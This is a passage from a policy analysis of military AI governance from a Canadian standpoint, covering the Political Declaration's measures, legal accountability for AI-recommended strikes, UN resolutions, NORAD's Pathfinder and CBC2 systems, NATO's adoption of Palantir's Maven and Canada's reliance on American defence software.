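| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses. Test it rigorously throughout its life. Build in safeguards, such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. |
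| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate care". Keep methods, data and documentation auditable by defence personnel. Train the people who use or approve a system to understand its limits and avoid over-trusting it. |
| Oversight | Austria | Take steps such as legal reviews to keep use lawful. Have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems. Minimise unintended bias. |

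The Political Declaration leaves states considerable discretion. Steene and Jenks explain that senior officials must oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, while other measures cover their use. Only a state's own defence personnel need to be able to audit a system, so the Declaration gives no access to foreign governments, journalists or victims' lawyers. Endorsing states also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they implement the measures, but each state decides what is appropriate.

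### What "appropriate care" requires

Canada's working group had the hardest subject, accountability, because lawyers have argued for over a decade about who is responsible for what an autonomous system does. In *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, West (2024) made a legal case to support Canada's leadership of the group. West is a national security law scholar and former Canadian army officer, and the Department of National Defence partly funded the paper.

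In West's reading, commanders and operators exercise "appropriate care" when they make conscious decisions about a particular use of a system, informed by how it works, their training on it, the target and surroundings, and international humanitarian law (IHL). The phrase is not a term in IHL. The Declaration's drafters avoided both "meaningful human control" and the American alternative, "appropriate human judgment", and West thinks a text meant to build consensus could hardly have used either.

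West then argues that AI is not inherently incompatible with IHL. A drone that can't tell a warship from a ferry is still lawful in a stretch of sea that contains only warships. The law presumes that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian, and developers can weight software heavily towards that answer. Under the duty to take feasible precautions, commanders should use an available tool where feasible if it identifies civilians better than the staff do, and may not rely on it if it does so worse.

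West relies on two existing doctrines of accountability. Under command responsibility, commanders answer for their own acts, and for war crimes by subordinates that they knew or had reason to know about and failed to prevent or punish. Under state responsibility, whatever a country's armed forces do in an armed conflict counts as the state's own act. West concludes that there is no accountability gap, and that Canada should stop debating one and instead work out what a commander needs before relying on a system: predictable behaviour, training for both people and software, and discipline, including routine investigation and punishment of misuse.

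The practical advice is sound even if the legal conclusion is wrong. The conclusion is less secure because command responsibility developed to deal with crimes by human subordinates, and software can't commit a crime. If no person in the chain had a guilty mind, there may have been no crime for the commander to prevent.

### A recommended target

Suppose a decision-support tool recommends striking a house as an enemy command post, although the enemy left a week earlier. The commander approves the strike, which kills a family.

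Under IHL, the strike's legality depends on whether the commander did everything feasible to verify the target, and whether the expected civilian harm was excessive, given the information available at the time. The deaths alone do not make it unlawful. The tool's recommendation does not relieve the commander of either duty. If the commander knew that the tool often used old data and approved the strike in twenty seconds without checking, that was a failure to take precautions. The state would have to end the practice, give assurances that it would not recur, and make reparations. Convicting the commander would be harder, because a prosecutor would have to prove a war crime, including its mental element, and carelessness might not be enough.

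Now suppose that the commander checked recent drone footage and asked for a second source, but an unforeseeable software error had corrupted all the data. West accepts that no individual is criminally liable for such an error and relies on state responsibility instead. The strike is attributable to the state, but state responsibility also requires a breach, and there arguably wasn't one if the commander did everything feasible. West's account of distinction supports this conclusion, since it judges an attack by what the commander could know at launch. The family might receive a voluntary payment, but it would be hard to say that anyone was legally accountable.

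West replies to this sort of objection that artillery can also kill civilians without anyone being at fault, so the question should be whether AI makes accountability worse than it already is. That is a fair test, but AI may well make accountability worse, because West also says the risk of unforeseeable error is greater in weapons that use AI.

The Declaration's measures could change the facts to which these rules apply, but would not change the rules themselves. Testing might have shown that the tool was unreliable when its data was more than a day old. Audit records would let military investigators reconstruct what the commander saw. Training would also weaken a claim of ignorance, because a commander who had learned about the problem with old data would have reason to expect mistakes.

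The training against over-trust probably matters most. If the tool recommended 200 targets and 10 were wrong, a commander who caught eight of the errors would leave two wrongful strikes, while one who mostly deferred to the software and caught only one would leave nine, even though both were "in the loop". The NATO Association of Canada's *AI and Warfare* (2026) reports that speakers at a Toronto panel that included an adviser from Canada's defence AI Centre warned about this "rubber stamping".

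### Canada at the General Assembly

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. In *Canada's Views on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, the Canadian government said it hoped future resolutions would go further on automation bias and operators' overreliance on AI. It described human control and oversight as central to responsible use. It also wanted states to balance sharing AI with keeping sensitive military technology from adversaries. Most of the paper's examples of beneficial uses were humanitarian, such as predicting floods and mapping food insecurity, and it did not discuss software that recommends targets.

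Canada co-sponsored the follow-up, resolution 80/58, in December 2025. That October, Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Canada* (2025) had called the country "fully supportive" and thanked the sponsors for keeping the cost down. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5 and scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) records that the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. The paper also reports a concern that initiatives outside the UN, such as REAIM and the Political Declaration, could fragment work on the subject and undermine more inclusive efforts. Canada's co-sponsorship suggests that it sees no conflict between the UN process and the outside initiatives it also supports.

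### Washington since 2025

The American vote was part of a wider change after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. According to Ariga, the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for putting leading commercial models into operational settings within 30 days of their public release. It treats the risk of moving too slowly as greater than the risk of "imperfect alignment". This is hard to reconcile with the rigorous testing within well-defined uses that the United States had asked 53 other states to accept.

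On 5 June 2026 Trump issued a memo telling the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. According to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the memo also requires that AI systems respect the chain of command and that the directive on autonomous weapons be updated. The update matters to Canada because the Declaration borrowed from American policy. The existing 2023 directive required "appropriate care" from anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon. If the new version drops or weakens that standard, Canada could be promoting a rule that the United States no longer follows.

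None of this formally ended the Declaration, whose text has no expiry date and no procedure for leaving. The working groups were supposed to contribute to a second plenary in 2025, but they meet in private, so outsiders can't easily judge their progress. Canada, at least, still treats the Declaration as current. The speakers in Toronto in May 2026 emphasised Canadian efforts to implement it through testing frameworks, bias screening and oversight.

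### Achievable norms or a substitute for law

The case for voluntary norms is that middle powers can't get much more. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, presented the Declaration as the blueprint for a growing consensus, though not a treaty. Ariga thinks sweeping legal prohibitions are unlikely to gain consensus and suggests that US allies use their place in technology supply chains instead. They could make access to joint projects conditional on testing, auditability and incident reporting. Voluntary norms also apply to software that no proposed treaty on autonomous weapons would cover, including the tool that recommended the house.

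Project Ploughshares took a more critical view in 2023, arguing that most of Canada's allies were steering the discussion of autonomous weapons towards codes of conduct and that Canada had allowed its own instruction to seek a ban to lapse. The push for negotiations in Geneva strengthens this criticism because it offered Canada a real alternative, on terms that Martin considers close to Canada's own.

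The first reading is the better one for decision support, logistics and intelligence, because voluntary norms have no treaty to displace there. It has become weaker for weapons, because the best reason to prefer a declaration was that the United States would join it, and in 2026 the United States declined to sign even a non-binding text. Endorsing states also agreed that the Declaration would not prejudice talks elsewhere, so Canada could keep its commitments and still support binding rules on weapons.

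Canada could also make its promises more credible on its own by publishing how it tests targeting software, naming the official responsible for military AI, and writing the Declaration's measures into contracts with suppliers. Gupta, in Policy Options, suggests a plainer commitment not to use any AI-assisted weapon that can pick out and attack people without a human making that decision. The government could adopt this commitment at home and then argue for it at NATO and the UN.

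## Working with allies: AI in NORAD and NATO

Canada rarely expects to fight alone, and much of the AI its forces use reaches them through alliances. Defence officials aim for interoperability, meaning that allied forces can share data and act together. At the simplest level, American software must be able to read and display a Canadian radar track. If the systems are also compatible, software on either side can act on the track, for example by assigning a fighter to it. If the rules are compatible too, both governments would permit the action. When data and systems match but the rules differ, Canadian data could support a strike that Canada's own lawyers would reject.

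An ally that adopts AI puts pressure on Canada to follow. If American sectors merge hundreds of sensor feeds in seconds and a Canadian sector still reports its tracks by telephone, the Canadian sector slows everyone down, and American officers have good reason to work around it. The Canadian Global Affairs Institute expected JADC2, the Pentagon's plan to link sensors and weapons across its services, to shape the modernisation of continental defence. It judged that Canada lagged in cloud computing, which the plan relies on.

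### Modernising NORAD

Canada and the United States set up the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in 1958. It watches for aircraft and missiles approaching either country, sends fighters to intercept aircraft, and warns of threats at sea. An American four-star general commands it, with a Canadian three-star general as deputy. The commander also heads US Northern Command (NORTHCOM), a US-only headquarters.

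In June 2022 Canada announced a $38.6 billion plan to modernise its part of NORAD over 20 years. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s NORAD Modernization Plan* allots $6.9 billion to surveillance and $4.13 billion to command and control, including cloud computing and machine learning. More than half of the total goes to infrastructure and air-to-air missiles. The plan gives no separate figure for AI. The dates below come from the Government of Canada's *NORAD modernization project timelines*, except those for the information system, which come from the Department of National Defence's *Modernized Command and Control Information System*.

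| Project | Purpose | Planned capability | Stated role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Over-the-Horizon Radar | Early warning from the US border to the Arctic Circle | Initial 2028, full 2031 | None |
| Polar Over-the-Horizon Radar | Early warning over and beyond the northernmost approaches | Initial 2032, full 2033 | None |
| Cloud-Based Command and Control (CBC2) | One picture from many sensors, with proposed responses | Full 2030 | Machine learning |
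| Modernized Command and Control Information System | Fusing and sharing data on their way from sensor to weapon | Initial 2032/33, final 2034/35 | Unspecified; requirements still open |

The existing North Warning System is a chain of radars that can't detect anything below the horizon, according to NAADSN's *Canada’s Arctic Over the Horizon Radar* (2025). An over-the-horizon radar bounces its signals off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, which lets it reach much further. Canada is adapting an Australian design. In March 2026 it chose the engineering firm Stantec and its partners for the first phase, according to The Watch's *Canada picks consortium for first phase of Arctic Over-the-Horizon Radar* (2026). It has also awarded BAE Systems Australia a $2.5 billion contract, according to Shephard Media's *US, Canada advance with over-the-horizon radar programmes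 to close NORAD surveillance gaps*. The schedule may already have slipped, since the Department of National Defence's *Arctic Over the Horizon Radar* says the system will have an initial capability by December 2029, not 2028.

AI matters to these radars mainly because separate software will have to combine their data with everything else NORAD collects. A NORAD official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the command expected to upgrade CBC2 to work with the new radar. The information system, which could cost up to $4.99 billion, is still at the stage of comparing options.

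### What Pathfinder found

The best-documented AI in NORAD is Pathfinder, CBC2's predecessor. An American team prototyped it in just over a year. It merged data from over 300 military, commercial and government sensors, according to Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a single feed can produce 400 to 500 million records a day, and that machine learning filtered out noise such as weather and clouds. Canada helped pay for the program, according to Janes.

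NORAD tested Pathfinder on sensor data from a day in 2015 when a man flew a gyrocopter, a small open aircraft, into central Washington and no single system recognised it. With Pathfinder, the gyrocopter was easy to find. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the testers knew there was something to find. A fairer test would also count how many birds and clouds the software flags on an ordinary day, but NORAD has not published that number.

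Defense Daily reported that General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, also said staff had previously left about 98 per cent of the North Warning System's data unanalysed. Much of the discarded data was clutter, so this doesn't mean they missed 98 per cent of aircraft. Commanders have about 12 minutes to decide what to do about a suspected attack, and the head of the Pentagon unit that built the prototype told Air Force Times that the system had "cut minutes off that".

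Pathfinder grew into CBC2, which the Canadian air defence sector in North Bay, Ontario, demonstrated in January 2024. The software uses AI to help merge sensor data, and it develops courses of action for leaders to choose from, according to the Department of National Defence's *Canadian Air Defence Sector introduces new cloud-based command-and-control system* (2024). By September 2024, the US Air Force had delivered it to every NORAD air defence sector, with the American company SAIC as main contractor (DefenseScoop, *Air Force deploys cloud-based C2 capability to all NORAD air defense sectors*, 2024). Neither country has published the software's error rates or explained how the software chooses the options it offers.

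### An unknown aircraft over the Arctic

Suppose a radar on the Arctic coast picks up an aircraft flying south with no flight plan and no signal from its transponder, the radio device that identifies it.

The software acts first, discarding returns that look like weather, joining the others into a track, and comparing the track with flight plans and data from other sensors. NORAD has not published how CBC2 weighs this evidence, but a standard method is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a threat by how much likelier each observation would be if the threat were real than if it were not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one unexplained track in 1,000 is a foreign bomber, that the track's speed and height are 20 times as likely for a bomber as for other traffic, and that a silent transponder is 15 times as likely. The odds rise from 1:999 to 300:999, a probability of about 23 per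 cent. The track would go to the top of an operator's list, although it would still probably be harmless.

The calculation assumes that the two clues are independent. If most harmless aircraft flying at that speed and height also lack a working transponder, the missing signal adds almost nothing and the probability is nearer 2 per cent. An operator who sees only the ranking can't tell whether the clues are independent.

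CBC2 then helps produce possible responses, such as launching fighters or continuing to watch. According to a military press release quoted in The War Zone's *North American Airspace Defense Getting Cloud-Based Backbone Next Month*, operators can create "machine-generated courses of action" and send out the result over machine-to-machine links. Officers decide whether to intercept. If they send Canadian CF-18s, the pilots can look at the aircraft and give commanders evidence that radar can't.

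Canadian law and government decisions govern the use of force over Canadian territory. International aviation law also forbids states to fire on civil aircraft in peacetime in almost all cases. In February 2023, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ordered NORAD to bring down an unidentified object over Yukon, and an American F-22 shot it down. NORAD had just made its radar filters more sensitive to slow objects after a Chinese balloon crossed the continent. People made every decision in that case, and the object they destroyed was still probably harmless. President Joe Biden later said that it and two others were most likely private or research balloons.

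NORAD would track a ballistic missile and warn both governments, but any attempt to shoot it down would be an American operation. Defence against cruise missiles stays with NORAD. VanHerck told Breaking Defense (*Canada is still interested in Golden Dome*, 2026) that for a ballistic missile he would have had to "change hats" and act as head of NORTHCOM. The same general may therefore move from joint to American authority within minutes while looking at much the same data. Canada has not disclosed whether the options on the screen reflect Canadian restrictions.

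### NATO's principles and Maven

NATO has no equivalent of NORAD's shared watch over Canadian airspace, but it has gone further in writing rules for AI. Its defence ministers agreed a first AI strategy in October 2021, as NATO (2021) announced. The strategy set six principles of responsible use:

- lawfulness
- responsibility and accountability
- explainability and traceability
- reliability
- governability, which includes being able to switch off a system that misbehaves
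- bias mitigation

NATO's principles overlap heavily with the Political Declaration, so Canada took on few new ideas by accepting both. In October 2022 the alliance described its new Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board as a forum to help allies put the principles into practice (NATO (2022)). The revised strategy of July 2024 took account of generative AI and made interoperability between allies' AI systems a priority (NATO (2024)).

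On 25 March 2025, the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) bought the Maven Smart System from Palantir, an American software company, in the alliance's largest known step in using AI. Maven supports intelligence fusion, targeting, planning and decision-making using tools that include large language models, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The purchase took six months from the statement of the requirement, and the agency described it as one of the fastest in NATO's history. The agency promises safe and secure use, but its announcement does not describe any test against the six principles.

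By March 2026 NATO had installed Palantir's Maven Smart System at its supreme headquarters in Belgium and its command in Brunssum, the Netherlands, and its command in Norfolk, Virginia, was next. Vice Admiral James Morley, the deputy commander at Norfolk, said, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*). Even if Canada doesn't buy Maven, its soldiers could receive orders that rest partly on Maven's analysis, because Canada leads NATO's brigade in Latvia. The public record doesn't show which of Maven's functions NATO uses for targeting, or how thoroughly recommendations are checked before they reach a national contingent.

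Canada's own contribution is mostly to innovation. Halifax hosts the North American office of DIANA, NATO's accelerator for start-ups whose products have both civilian and military uses. On 21 November 2026, Canada also became the 25th ally, and the first from North America, to join the NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in such companies (Department of National Defence, *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund*, 2026). *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m* (Dina, 2026) puts the commitment at €64.59 million, or about $100 million. The money may help Canadian AI firms find allied customers, but it gives Canada no control over the software NATO already uses.

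### Dependence on American systems

The case for shared systems starts from geography. Canada can't afford to watch and defend its territory alone, and the United States will defend its northern approaches with or without Canadian help. Fergusson (2026) argues that investing in NORAD reduces the risk that Washington will make homeland defence a purely national task again. Canada would then lose warning data and its say when officers decide what to do over Canadian territory. On this view, Canadians have more influence using American software inside NORAD than using their own outside it.

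The case against using shared American software is that Canada may also have to accept American decisions about how it is developed and used. The US Air Force runs CBC2's development, and Canadian operators give feedback as users. The Pentagon now wants to field new AI models very quickly, so updates could arrive faster than Canada can test them. Software developed for warning can also be used for targeting. Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification* reported that US Central Command used algorithms developed for Pathfinder to identify drone targets in the Middle East. This was not obviously improper, but Canada had helped to fund Pathfinder, and there is no public sign that it had any say in the new use.

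Events in 2026 made the worry less theoretical. In May the Pentagon paused the Permanent Joint Board on Defense, a bilateral advisory forum created in 1940, and accused Canada of failing to make credible progress on its commitments (CTV News, *U.S. pausing long-standing military board with Canada*). In November reports emerged of a classified memo by Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth restricting military cooperation with Canada. Canada's defence minister, David McGuinty, said he had not seen the memo and that cooperation continued, and the Republican senator Mike Rounds said it did not affect NORAD (Hollingsworth 2026, *Canada, U.S. leaders respond to Pentagon memo report*). NORAD has so far been more stable than the political relationship around it. In January, *North American Defence Cooperation* (Charron 2026) had found no sign that the command was cancelling or altering posts.

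One way to reduce dependence is to buy from other suppliers. The Defence Industrial Strategy favours domestic suppliers, and in June 2026 Canada and France agreed to exchange classified information on defence, space and AI (Global News' *Canada and France to deepen intelligence exchanges, Carney says in Paris*). RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary by three guest contributors to the British think tank, proposes a British-Canadian partnership with a jointly funded defence AI accelerator, shared procurement standards and common testbeds. It also notes that Canada was the first country outside the EU to join SAFE, the EU's €150 billion defence procurement program.

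These partnerships would help most with testing and with software that Canada uses on its own, such as logistics and intelligence tools. They can't easily replace CBC2, because NORAD's sectors need one shared picture and the US Air Force supplies it. Turning to NATO wouldn't avoid American software either, since NATO chose Palantir. But the Arctic radar shows that a NORAD system can be compatible without being American.

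Negotiating better terms for the American software seems more achievable than replacing it. Canada could ask for access to logs, the right to test each update, and a working fallback if Washington cuts off the service. The best opportunity is the new command-and-control information system, because its requirements are still open and the project doesn't enter its definition phase until 2029/30.

### Golden Dome

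Golden Dome, the missile shield President Trump announced in May 2025, is the hardest version of this problem. It is meant to stop ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles, partly with interceptors in space. Canada had stayed out of American ballistic missile defence since 2005, but in July 2025 the defence minister lifted all restrictions on air and missile defence, according to a witness before a House of Commons committee. Trump has said that joining would cost Canada $61 billion. In February 2026 Carney said that Canada would take part if the project served its interests, and the defence department told Breaking Defense that talks were continuing.

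Neither government has announced an agreement for Canada to join Golden Dome, which may amount to less than Trump promised. In August, the general in charge warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made its funding a priority (Novelly, 2026, *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*).

The public record doesn't show what AI would do in the shield, or what Canada has asked about it. Some automation is very likely, since a long-range missile's engines burn for only a few minutes and a space-based interceptor would have to reach it in that time. People might have to set the conditions for firing in advance and leave the choice of targets to software. Canada's standard of appropriate human involvement might allow that against missiles, as it seems to for a ship's gun. But if Canada supplies only radar data and NORTHCOM still controls the engagement,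 American rules will determine how much human involvement is enough.
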